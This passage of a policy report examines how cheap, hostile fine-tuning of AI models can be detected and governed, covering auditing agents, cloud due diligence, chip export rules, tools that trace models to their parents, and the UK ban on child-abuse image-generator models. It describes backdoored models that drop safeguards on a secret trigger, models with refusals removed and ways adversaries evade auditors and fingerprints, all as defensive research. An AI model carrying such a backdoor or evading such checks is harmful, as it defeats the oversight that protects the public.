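| All tools | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |
| Ten audits with data and questions, reviewed by another agent | 49.4 | 50.7 | 55.8 |

In the main result, the method flagged 90 of 160 harmful audits (56.2 per cent) and one of 100 harmless ones, a 1 per cent false-positive rate. A threshold high enough to avoid that false alarm would have cut detection to 6.2 per cent, so the result depends heavily on the threshold. Having another agent review ten audits was steadier, with 49.4 per cent detection and no false alarms. But the harmless audits covered only five models, and a commercial service would receive many kinds of job unlike any of them.

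The models that scored high despite being fine-tuned for harmless purposes had often changed for the worse. The Kashmiri model sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very coherently. Another model had learned to write insecure code for teaching, but an attacker could use that code too. In such cases, the agent was right that the model had become less safe, and the alarm was false only because the customer had meant no harm. Some of these alarms would count as correct under a rule that banned releasing any model with weakened safeguards, whatever the customer's intention.

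The invented service from the start of this subject handles a million jobs a year, of which a hundred are forbidden. At the headline rates, the agent would catch about 56 of the hundred and wrongly flag about 10,000 innocent jobs, so only one flag in 180 would be correct. Checking a flag is much easier here than in a data centre full of other people's chips, because the reviewer already has the data, the model and the customer's name. At half an hour per flag, checking them all would take about 5,000 hours a year, or roughly three full-time reviewers. The provider could also withhold each flagged model until someone had reviewed it.

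The 44 missed jobs are the bigger problem. Egler and colleagues say that attackers could still often evade the agent, and that it needs more work before a company could rely on it. Its detection rate also depends on which model it is built on. When the agent could only read the training data and question the original and fine-tuned models, it detected 16.6 per cent of attacks using OpenAI's o3 and 20.3 per cent using Sonnet 4, at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. Sonnet 4 is now an old model, so a newer one might well do better.

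### Which models customers can still fine-tune

OpenAI is closing the service that all these studies used. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. Remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027, using models in the GPT-4.1 family, which dates from April 2025. Their existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models, so the company will still have fine-tuned models to monitor. The notice gives no reason for the closure.

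Microsoft's service covers more models. In May 2026, its *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, with GPT-5 in a private preview. It also listed four open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The list may have shrunk since, because Microsoft had said it might end training of GPT-4o from late September. Egler and colleagues, writing in October 2025, also mention services from Google and Anthropic. Anthropic's was for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and ran on Amazon's cloud.

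The closed models named here are all older than their developers' best models. Someone who wants to fine-tune a recent, very large model is more likely to choose an open-weight one on a service such as Thinking Machines' Tinker. The company running such a service can check data, models and accounts in the same way. But a customer it turns away can download the same weights and train them elsewhere, which nobody can do with GPT-4.1.

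### Companies that rent out chips

Most people who want to fine-tune a large model outside a model provider's service rent chips. A cloud company that rents out bare chips gives the customer control of the machine and does not normally look at the data or the model. It knows the name on the account, the method of payment, the type and number of chips, and the hours of use. It may also have power readings, but these do not reveal what a model is learning.

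To a cloud company, the $15 run is an order for one H100 for three hours. A customer who uses the same chip for three hours to render video, simulate a protein or run a chatbot gets the same bill, so neither the price nor the size of the order would give anyone a reason to pick out the fine-tuning. A company that rented out 100,000 chips around the clock, with an average order of three chip-hours, would handle 800,000 orders a day.

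*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies help enforce AI rules the way banks help enforce rules on money laundering. The companies would verify who their customers are, keep records of the computing each customer buys, and cut off those who break the rules. The paper argues that companies already hold most of the necessary information, much of it for billing, and can use it to tell roughly what type of work a customer is doing and how much computation the customer has used.

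The proposal applies to very large customers. Its main example is the since-revoked 2023 US executive order, which would have made American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained certain models with more than 10^26 operations. At $5 per chip-hour and the usual 40 per cent efficiency, a run of that size costs about $350 million and is 24 million times the size of the $15 run.

Lowering the reporting threshold far enough to include a cheap fine-tune would overwhelm an authority with reports about ordinary work. It would be more practical for cloud companies to verify small customers' identities without reporting them, as banks already do for people with very little money. Identity checks would not reveal a forbidden fine-tune while the chip was running. They could help later, if investigators found an illegal model and wanted to know whether a suspect had rented a suitable chip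 in the week before it appeared. This would work only if the cloud company had kept its records long enough and the suspect had rented a chip instead of owning one.

### The American chip rule of November 2026

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires some data centres to find out more about their customers, though for a different purpose. American export controls stop Chinese companies from buying many advanced AI chips, but had not stopped them from renting the same chips in other countries. The Commerce Department advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power remotely fell outside the controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

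The new rule narrows that exception. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, anyone who exports or transfers the chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Computing power is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic:

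990 × 16 = 15,840

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 H100s

Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading one customer's chips over several linked buildings. Operators that already supplied more than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

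The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires data centres to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on direct and indirect owners. This resembles part of what Heim and colleagues wanted. But the checks focus on who owns the customer, and the rule mainly targets the training of advanced models by companies in the listed countries. A French company with no owners in those countries could rent the same chips to fine-tune a model for hostile purposes without raising any questions under the rule.

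Even for Chinese companies, the threshold is far too high to affect cheap fine-tuning. At 40 per cent of full speed, 758 H100s could complete the $15 run in 14 seconds. In 38 days, they could perform 10^24 FLOP, the size at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training altogether. The threshold may change, because the rule is interim and the government is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

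### Privacy and trade secrets

When a provider checks hosted fine-tuning, software, and sometimes a person, examines what customers upload. Those files may contain confidential material, such as a hospital's clinical notes or a manufacturer's description of an unreleased product. To limit what it keeps, Microsoft does not store the training data for its evaluations and records only whether the customer may use the model. It runs the evaluations in a private workspace for each customer, in the same region as the customer's other data.

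That arrangement suits the hospital but not an investigator. A year later, the evaluation record would show that a model had failed but not what the customer had tried to teach it, and customers can delete the files they uploaded. A provider could spare most customers by keeping the evidence only for jobs that fail. But at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, it would still keep the confidential data of 10,000 of every million innocent customers.

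An auditing agent also raises a confidentiality problem, because it reads the training data closely and questions the model about it. In the experiment by Egler and colleagues, an Anthropic model audited fine-tuning done on OpenAI's service. Few businesses would want their training data to pass from one AI company to another. A provider could avoid this by building the auditor on its own model, but then nobody independent would check the result.

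Even the billing records of companies that rent out chips can be sensitive. The number of chip-hours a developer buys may reveal how large its next model will be, and some of the largest cloud companies develop competing models. Heim and colleagues respond that cloud companies already have this information, that a scheme would not have to expose customers' code, data or weights, and that it would need to cover only the largest users.

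This answer is convincing for a $350 million training run but not for a $15 one, because the billing records that protect customers' privacy also lack the detail needed to distinguish a hostile fine-tune from a few hours of video rendering. To find one, a cloud company would have to inspect the files of everyone who rented even a single chip. A provider of hosted fine-tuning can reasonably require this inspection of anyone using its own model. Someone who rents a bare machine has a stronger claim to privacy, and strict inspection would give both privacy-conscious customers and criminals a reason to buy their own graphics cards instead of renting.

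## Tracing a published model to its parent

When people fine-tune a model on their own machines or on rented chips, no provider reads the training data or tests the result. But if they publish the finished model, an investigator can download it and try to work out which model it came from and what the fine-tuning changed.

Publishers often don't name the parent of a model they release. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Each has a field for naming the model's parent, but publishers can leave it blank, and nobody checks what they enter. An earlier survey cited in the paper found no documented parent for over 60 per cent of models. An authority would struggle to apply the EU's one-third rule to a model whose parent is unknown.

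modelDNA is a free program that tries to fill the gap. A user enters the name of a repository, and about two minutes later the program reports which well-known model, if any, the weights seem to come from. It runs on an ordinary laptop.

### Comparing a sample of the weights

The weights of a 7-billion-weight model fill about 15 gigabytes, but modelDNA reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of them. It starts with the index at the top of each file, which lists the matrices and where each one begins. Developers name their matrices differently, so the program translates the names into standard roles. It then uses each matrix's role, layer and size to pick 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers from that matrix. The positions look random but are the same for every model with matrices of that shape, so the program always compares numbers from the same positions. From a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns,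 it reads one number in 32.

The program compares the sample with stored samples from 37 well-known base models, in four ways:

- the sampled weights themselves, position by position
- how the spread of the weights (their standard deviation) rises and falls from layer to layer
- the short lists of scaling numbers and offsets between the large matrices, which it reads in full
- the largest singular values of some matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in its main directions

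The first comparison is usually decisive if nobody has tried to hide the parent. It treats the two samples as long lists of numbers, a and b, and calculates their cosine:

cosine = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in list a. Identical lists have a cosine of 1, and unrelated weights have a cosine close to 0. Bin Adil and Aamir tested a compressed copy of Mistral 7B, a French open-weight model, and found a cosine of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

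### Why cheap fine-tuning is easy to trace

A short training run moves the weights only slightly. If the change is unrelated to the original weights and r is its size relative to them, the cosine between parent and child is:

cosine = 1 ÷ √(1 + r²)

In the modelDNA tests, Nous-Hermes, a fine-tune of Llama 2, had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with its parent. By this formula, the training changed the weights by about 2 per cent of their size. The change was so small that modelDNA identified the right parent but misclassified the model as a compressed copy. A cosine of 0.9 would require a change nearly half as large as the weights.

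In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) measured how a model's resemblance to its parent fades with more training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on different shares of the 52,000 Alpaca examples and compared each result with the original using two measures. Trace compares the overall size of the matrices from layer to layer. Subspace alignment measures whether each matrix still stretches its inputs in the same directions, focusing on the directions that have turned most. Both equal 1 when nothing has changed.

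| Model compared with its parent | Trace | Subspace alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 10 per cent of Alpaca | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 25 per cent | 0.998 | 0.935 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 50 per cent | 0.998 | 0.903 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all of Alpaca | 0.998 | 0.889 |
| Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.997 | 0.814 |
| Alibaba's own chat version of Qwen3-4B | 0.998 | 0.208 |

Trace identifies the parent in every row, even after a developer's full post-training. Subspace alignment falls steadily as the training data grows, so it also roughly indicates how much training took place. The EU's AI Office could perhaps use it to check a modifier's own estimate of the computation used. The office would have to calibrate it for each parent, since Alibaba's chat versions of two Qwen2.5 models scored 0.823 and 0.632.

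A $15 fine-tuning run is hard to notice while it happens because it is so cheap. It also leaves the parent model's weights almost unchanged, so the parent is easy to recognise once the result is published.

Hiding a model's parent takes work beyond the fine-tuning itself. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that deliberate disguises can defeat three of their four comparisons, and that published attacks have defeated fingerprints once thought robust. They do not claim to catch an adversary who has the resources to retrain the model on a large scale.

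Distillation leaves no trace of the teacher in the student's weights, because the student learns from the teacher's answers without copying its weights. A scan of s1's weights could point to Qwen, its starting model, but not to Gemini, its teacher.

### Guarding against false accusations

Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false match the worst mistake their program can make, because an honest developer may then face a public charge of plagiarism. They accept more missed matches in return for fewer false ones, since missing a fine-tuned model leaves the investigator no worse off than before.

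A formula combines the four comparisons into a probability that the suspect model descends from a given base model. When the program cannot make a comparison, it substitutes the average score for unrelated models, so missing data does not make a match look more likely. The program reports a match only if the probability is at least 90 per cent, and labels the evidence "suggestive, not conclusive" if it is between 50 and 90 per cent. Even for a clear match, it states only that the weights are statistically consistent with descent from the named model, and it prints the typical scores of unrelated models alongside.

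The developers fitted the formula on small artificial models. They release a new version only if it produces no false matches among independently trained artificial models with the same design.

For a more realistic test, they chose 15 public models whose parents are known from the developers' own documentation, and set two aside as cases the program was not expected to handle. The program picked the right parent for all 13 of the others, out of eight candidates. It also made 107 comparisons between models from different families and reported no matches. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94 and the highest for a wrong one was 0.66. (The paper also says that no score fell between 0.50 and 0.90, which the 0.66 contradicts.)

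This is a good result on a small test. Even if the 107 comparisons were independent, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 2.8 per cent despite zero errors. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that 13 true matches are too few to show whether a score of 0.94 means a 94 per cent chance. The program also failed to match SOLAR, one of the two models they set aside, which its developers had made by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers.

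modelDNA can also sometimes work out the recipe of a merged model, which matters because Chan and colleagues warned in 2023 that groups could share the cost of training by merging their models. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average of the parents' weights. The program always samples the same positions, so the merged model's sample is the same weighted average of the parents' samples, and ordinary statistics can recover the proportions. For a model called Monarch-7B, whose published recipe was 36, 34 and 30 per cent, the program estimated 37.1, 34.7 and 29.1. It still labelled the result ambiguous, partly because two of the parents were very similar. The user must also supply a list of possible parents, and an incomplete list gives misleading proportions.

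### Tracing a model from its answers

When a company offers a fine-tuned model only through a website, an investigator cannot see the model's weights and has to rely on its answers. The investigator still needs the suspected parent's weights, or at least the probabilities the parent assigns to possible answers, which are easy to get if the parent is open-weight.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLMPrint, which searches for prompts that make the parent model only slightly more likely to choose one word than another. A fine-tuned descendant tends to choose the same word as the parent, while an unrelated model is much more likely than a descendant to choose the other. The standard test uses 300 such prompts and counts how often the suspect model's choice matches the parent's.

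If agreement between unrelated models were a coin toss on each prompt, their agreement rate would rarely differ from 50% by more than 9 percentage points. But models can also agree because they learned from similar text, so the team measured how often real unrelated models agreed and set the threshold a chosen distance above the average.

Preparing the 300 prompts took about 60 hours on one professional graphics card. If the suspect's service reveals the probabilities of possible next words, as some do, the check takes 14 seconds. Otherwise, the investigator has to send each prompt about 100 times to see which word comes up more often, and a company might notice or limit those 30,000 requests. The fine-tuned models that the test missed had often lost a lot of general ability in training. An owner who knew the exact prompts could evade the test completely, but one who knew only the general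 method almost never could.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, use multiple-choice questions instead. They look for questions that the parent confidently gets wrong, whatever the order of the options, and on which unrelated models seldom choose the same wrong answer. A teacher might similarly suspect copying when two exam papers contain the same odd mistakes. In one example with 40 selected questions, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the parent's answer 39 times. A model from a later Qwen series did so 10 times, as expected from guessing among four options. The gap was much smaller with 40 random questions, where the scores were 32 and 21.

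The table compares these methods with the two that read the weights.

| Method | What the investigator needs from the suspect | Test | True matches found | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| modelDNA | Part of the weights | 13 descendants, 107 wrong pairings | 13 of 13 | None |
| Trace | All the weights | Models with a shared parent against models of different sizes from one series | All | None |
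| LLMPrint | Word probabilities | 463 fine-tuned models | 90 to 97 per cent | 0 to 0.6 per cent |
| LLMPrint | Text only | The same 463 models | 87 to 96 per cent | 0 to 1.5 per cent |
| Stemma | Text only | 770 pairs of models | 87.8 per cent | 1 per cent |

The weights clearly give stronger evidence, though the tests differ too much to rank exactly. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the suspect's owner does not try to evade the questions.

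Even a test with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would wrongly identify 29,000 of 2.9 million unrelated models as descendants of a given parent.

### Huawei and Upstage

In July 2025, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused the Chinese company Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had presented the model as its own work. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) sets out the evidence. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model and Qwen2.5-14B is not, but developers can convert a model like Qwen2.5-14B into a mixture-of-experts model by copying parts of it, and the attention matrices can survive the conversion.

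The group calculated the spread of the weights in each layer's attention matrices, producing one curve per model for each of four types of matrix. They then measured how closely the two models' curves rose and fell together. The four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The group also found similar patterns in another set of matrices, and showed that an older Qwen model's curves had survived a documented conversion of the same kind.

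Bin Adil and Aamir report that Huawei denied the claim. The group's online repository then disappeared. The argument continued in the international press, with no neutral party able to repeat the analysis.

The evidence has several weaknesses. Each curve has only one point per layer, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so curves from unrelated models can easily resemble each other. Correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9, which suggests that similar design and training can produce a score close to 0.927 without copying. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, too few to tell how often a score of 0.927 would occur by chance.

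Chen and colleagues later tested the same method on other models. It gave known fine-tunes scores between 0.999 and 1.000, well above Pangu's. It could not reliably distinguish unrelated models from models of different sizes in the same series. Yoon and colleagues could reply that Huawei reported training on 13 trillion tokens, enough to obscure traces of the parent model. That is possible, but it makes the accusation harder to test, because a lower score then counts as evidence of copying followed by heavy training.

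The correlation was a good reason to ask Huawei for its training records, but it does not prove copying. It gives even less support to the paper's further claims that Huawei may have fabricated parts of its technical report and that the model's main contributors probably knew of misconduct.

A Korean dispute six months later shows how such records can help. On 1 January 2026, Ko, the chief executive of another company, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B came from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). The claim was serious because Upstage was taking part in a national project that required models trained from scratch. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko's evidence was a 96.8 per cent similarity in parts of the models' LayerNorm parameters, which are short lists of numbers that rescale the signals between layers.

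Upstage replied the next day. According to Digital Today, the company's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, showed training logs and saved intermediate versions of the model to about 70 people from industry and government, and called the similarity a statistical illusion.

The arithmetic supports Kim. LayerNorm scaling numbers usually start at 1 and stay positive. Two unrelated lists that average 1 and typically vary by 18 per cent have a cosine similarity of 1 ÷ (1 + 0.18²), or about 0.97. *solar vs glm*, an analysis apparently posted by Ko's company, concluded that LayerNorm alone is not enough to determine whether one model derives from another. It used correlation, which ignores the shared average. By that measure, a model descended from GLM scored about 1.0 and an independent one about 0.02.

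### Finding out what a fine-tune taught

An investigator who knows the parent model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's and study the difference. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) showed in *Watch the Weights* that this difference can reveal behaviour that fine-tuning added, even when the investigator doesn't have the training data.

One monitoring method calculates the difference between the fine-tuned and original versions of two matrices in each layer, then finds the 20 directions in which that difference changes the output most. (A rank-16 LoRA adapter changes a matrix in at most 16 directions, so 20 would cover the whole change.) The method then runs the model on ordinary conversations and records the normal range of the model's internal signals along each direction. It raises an alarm if a later input pushes a signal outside that range.

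The main test used models with backdoors, which made them drop their safeguards only when a prompt contained a secret trigger. Across nine set-ups, the method flagged 93 to 100 per cent of such prompts the first time they appeared, and wrongly flagged fewer than 1 per cent of harmless ones. It was less consistent with three models that developers had trained to forget a subject, catching 36 to 95 per cent of questions about that subject.

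False alarms become rarer as the program processes more ordinary inputs. After n − 1 of them, the next one has about a 1 in n chance of setting a new high in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t ÷ n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate below 1 per cent would take 256,000 ordinary inputs. The number needed in practice should be lower, because one unusual input often sets records in several directions at once.

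An investigator can also get hints about a model's training from the same directions before anyone uses the model. In the official chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, Zhong and Raghunathan found signs of training on mathematics, emoji, Chinese ideological content and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They could check some of these findings against OLMo's public training data, but a person still has to interpret each direction.

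*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) describes a fingerprint based on refusals. The fingerprint is the difference between a model's internal signals when it reads harmful requests and when it reads harmless ones. It placed all 76 fine-tuned, merged or compressed models in the right family. In two models whose safeguards someone had removed, similarity to the parent fell to about 0.5, still far above the score of under 0.1 for unrelated models. A low score could therefore be a warning of tampering, but not proof, because some ordinary fine-tunes and merges scored below 0.7 and a pruned model (one with many weights deleted) scored about 0.3 against its relatives.

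Testing what the model does is more direct. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared public models with the official chat versions on 15 sets of questions. Eight models related to Llama 3.2 1B averaged 4.9 points lower on safety and 4.8 points lower on resisting requests for help with hacking. But one of the eight was Meta's pretrained model, which had never had the chat version's safety training. Without that model, the average losses shrink to 3.1 and 0.6 points.

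The individual results also show that intent is hard to infer from a score. A version whose publisher had deliberately weakened its refusals lost only 1.9 points on safety, while another fine-tune lost 14.2 and a third gained 6.2. A general test may also miss a backdoor, because the testers do not know the trigger.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) rated 20 ways of governing AI models in use against several kinds of adversary. Evaluation reporting (testing a model and publishing the results) was the only one rated adequate against fine-tuners at all three levels of skill and resources. Ansari reasons that fine-tuning changes what a model can do, and comparing the model with the original should reveal the change. Output filters were rated inadequate against moderately and highly capable fine-tuners, who can train a model to avoid triggering them.

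Ansari also marks the favourable rating for reconsideration, with good reason. Today's reports depend on the honesty of whoever runs the tests. A capable adversary could skip the evaluation, submit a different model, alter the report or publish only the good results. The rating is also one researcher's judgement about what should work, not a measured detection rate.

Independent testing would remove some of these weaknesses. If the weights are public, a tester can evaluate the published file, so the publisher cannot substitute a safer model. If the model is available only through a website, a tester could use questions like those in Stemma to help check whether the service runs a descendant of the declared parent. These questions would be less useful for detecting a swap between two versions of the same model, because the method relies on answers that survive fine-tuning.

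If the owner keeps the model private, investigators have no weights to compare and no answers to test. Someone who removes a model's refusals at home and uses it to write malicious code may publish only the code. Investigators would have to identify that person by other means and seize that person's computer before they could trace the model to its parent.

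## The United Kingdom's ban on models fine-tuned to produce child abuse images

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to create or own an AI model made or adapted to produce sexual images of children, even if the model never leaves a private computer. The offence has no compute threshold, so it applies equally to a model trained for a few minutes on a gaming card and to one trained for weeks in a data centre.

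### What the Act bans

Section 72 of the Act sets out the offence for England and Wales. It concerns a "CSA image-generator" (CSA stands for child sexual abuse), defined as a program, information in electronic form or a service "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" such images. The images can be photographs, fakes that look like photographs, or certain drawings and other pictures that British law already prohibits.

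The ban probably covers adapters because it includes the word "facilitating", even though adapters do nothing without the parent model. It also covers websites that produce the images on request, since these count as a "service".

The ban makes it an offence to make or adapt a model to produce child abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine. The ban also covers what British nationals and companies do abroad, and a company's directors are also guilty if they consented to the offence.

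The Act puts the burden of proving a defence on the accused:

- A person who possessed a generator can show that somebody sent it unasked and that they did not keep it for an unreasonable time.
- A person who possessed or supplied one can show that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. This defence is not available to someone who made one.
- Anyone can show that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings.
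- The intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the regulator for online safety, have defences for their official work.

Internet companies are exempt if they only carry or store what a user uploads, provided they did not know what it was and remove it promptly once they find out. Training a model for a customer is not listed among the exemptions. A company that sells fine-tuning would presumably have to argue that, because it did not know the customer's purpose, it had not adapted the model for the banned use.

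The Act creates nearly identical offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland, though the Scottish offence does not include the drawings. It also extends an existing ban on manuals about abusing children to cover guides to creating the images.

None of this took effect when the Act was passed. The Secretary of State chooses when section 72 starts, and Scottish ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice choose when their own offences start. In late August 2026, the official text still marked all three as not in force. By mid-October, ministers had made at least three sets of regulations bringing parts of the Act into force, so that may have changed.

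No prosecution or seizure under the new offence seems to have been reported by early December 2026. Once the offence takes effect, prosecutors will be able to charge people for still having such a model, but not for having made one before then.

### The gap in the earlier law

Making, possessing or sharing AI-generated abuse images was already illegal in the United Kingdom, but the models adapted to produce them were not. According to the government's factsheet on the Act (2026), offenders were training ordinary image generators on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child. Some sold the resulting models to other offenders at a large profit.

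The best-known evidence came from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed. In March 2025, its chief technology officer, Dan Sexton, told the parliamentary committee examining the bill that analysts had in one instance found 128 models, each trained on a different victim (IWF, *AI giving offenders 'DIY child sexual abuse' tool*, 2025). Some victims whose images offenders use this way are now adults, but offenders can still produce new images of them as children.

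Sexton also said that people could share the models freely online, and that uncertainty about the law led some people to do things they would have avoided if they had known those things were illegal. This observation came from the charity's work, and nobody has measured how many people a clear ban would deter.

According to the factsheet, the 128 models all came from links on one anonymous web page, so they are a poor guide to the total number in circulation. The IWF's regular statistics don't help much either, because they count images and videos rather than models. The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, a rise of 26,385 per cent according to the factsheet, which implies only 13 the year before. The increase is real and alarming, but the percentage is so large mostly because the starting figure was tiny.

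The number of reports seems to be a poor guide to the volume of material. The IWF announced in November 2025 that reports of AI-generated abuse material had risen from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. Items in the most severe category rose from 2,621 to 3,086, and their share of all illegal AI material rose from 41 to 56 per cent. Dividing the items by the shares suggests that the total fell by around 14 per cent, from about 6,400 items to 5,500, while the number of reports doubled.

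Research on models that imitate real people, mostly adults, gives a better idea of how cheap and common such adaptations are. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, a peer-reviewed conference paper, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched model descriptions on two public sharing sites. They found almost 35,000 models made to depict identifiable people, 96 per cent of them women. Many of the descriptions indicated that the model was for making intimate images. People had downloaded the models almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each.

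Training one of these models can take as little as 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card. Even at the $5 an hour assumed earlier for a much faster chip, that costs $1.25. The study shows that a law relying on the cost of training would miss almost all models of this type. It does not show how many people used the models or what they made, and it did not count models for producing child abuse images.

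### How investigators find the models

Some methods of detecting such a model find the model itself and others find only images made with it, but none detects the training as it happens.

| Route | Training | Stored model | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to a hotline | No | Only if someone has posted it or a link to it | Yes |
| Moderation by websites | No | Yes, if uploaded and recognised | Yes |
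| Search of a seized device | Possibly, from files left behind | Yes | Yes |
| Quick scan at the border | No | No | Only those already known to police |
| Authorised testing | No | Shows what a model supplied for testing can do | Only those produced in the test |

Reports mostly lead to images because people come across images far more often than model files. AI-generated material also accounted for only about one in 600 of the 311,610 reports of abuse material the IWF confirmed in 2025, assuming reports of it continued at their January to October rate.

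A website that hosts models can find a banned one from its title and description, or from a complaint. The new offence gives the host a strong reason to remove the model, because a host that knows about it and does nothing loses its exemption. But the exemption does not require hosts to search, so a model with an innocuous description may stay up. Further duties announced in November 2026 require platforms to remove users as soon as they share abuse material, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026). Those duties apply when someone shares such material, so they would help to find a model only indirectly.

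Searching a seized computer gives police the most evidence. They may find the model, the pictures used to train it, training records and the images it produced, and they usually know whose computer it is. But they first need a reason to seize it, often a report about images or a tip about the owner.

The Act also lets border officers require a traveller to unlock a phone or laptop if they reasonably suspect it contains abuse material. A scan of about 15 seconds then checks the device against the police's database of known abuse images. According to the factsheet, the scan misses images not in the database, which would include newly generated ones. The scan does not look for models, though it might find known images that an offender had collected for training.

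In trials, more than 80 per cent of travellers agreed to an examination. Officers examined 44 devices with consent, and 70 per cent, or about 31, yielded useful intelligence. A third of that intelligence concerned child protection. The factsheet does not explain how officers chose the travellers or how often the scan gave a false alarm, so these figures cannot be used to predict how the scan would perform on travellers in general. Under the new power, a traveller who refuses without reasonable cause to unlock a device can be arrested, and officers can seize the device for a full forensic search, which could find a model.

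Police could perhaps add the files of known models to the database, which would identify exact copies. The tools that trace a published model to its parent might also recognise altered copies, but nobody seems to have tested them for this.

Authorised testing is the only route that can work before anyone is harmed. Until now, a developer who tested whether its image generator could produce abuse images risked committing a crime by producing one. The Act lets the Secretary of State permit chosen organisations to run these tests. The government's original proposal named AI developers and child protection bodies, including the IWF, as possible testers. The permission can also cover possessing a banned generator to study it.

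The tests are voluntary for developers. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC argues in the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* that they should be compulsory. That seems right for developers who plan to release an image model's weights, because they cannot withdraw the model if it later fails a test. Even if a model passed, testers would learn little about what people could turn it into unless they also tried fine-tuning it themselves, which they could afford at a few dollars a run.

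### Bans on nudification tools

The offence applies only to images of children. The same Act has a separate offence for tools that make fake intimate images of adults, often called nudification tools. That second offence has been in force since 29 June 2026, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduced guidance for police that October.

This offence covers making, adapting and supplying a tool, but not possessing one. A tool falls within it if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think it was made or supplied to produce such images. The accused has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person depicted.

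The European Union's ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, works similarly. It covers systems intended to produce non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material, and systems that foreseeably produce them and lack adequate precautions.

| | UK ban on child abuse image-generators | UK ban on intimate image generators | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models and tools made for the purpose | Makers and suppliers of tools | Systems offered to users |
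| Owning one privately | Banned | Not banned | Generally not covered |
| Can precautions be a defence? | No | Yes, if all reasonable steps were taken | Yes, if the system was not intended for this |
| Main penalty | Up to 5 years in prison | Up to 3 years in prison | Fines |
| In force | Not by late August 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The European ban is easier to check than most rules on fine-tuning, because an app that sells images has to show the public what it does. A regulator can read the advertising and try the product. The regulator can also act against general-purpose image generators with poor safeguards, which the British ban on child abuse image-generators was not designed to cover. However, the European ban generally does not apply to someone who adapts a model at home and keeps it there, as the British law does, because that person offers nothing to users.

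### What a ban on the model itself achieves

Prosecutors using section 72 would not have to estimate how much computation was used to train a model or find out how much was used to train the original model. The European one-third rule for modified models requires both. A $1.25 run is so far below that rule's threshold that it would still fall below it even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

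The ban also makes innocent matches much less likely. A detector that recognises training from a chip's power draw will mostly flag lawful work, because most training is lawful. But hardly anyone other than investigators and authorised testers has a good reason to own a model made for producing child abuse images, so there is little left to dispute once police have found one and established its purpose.

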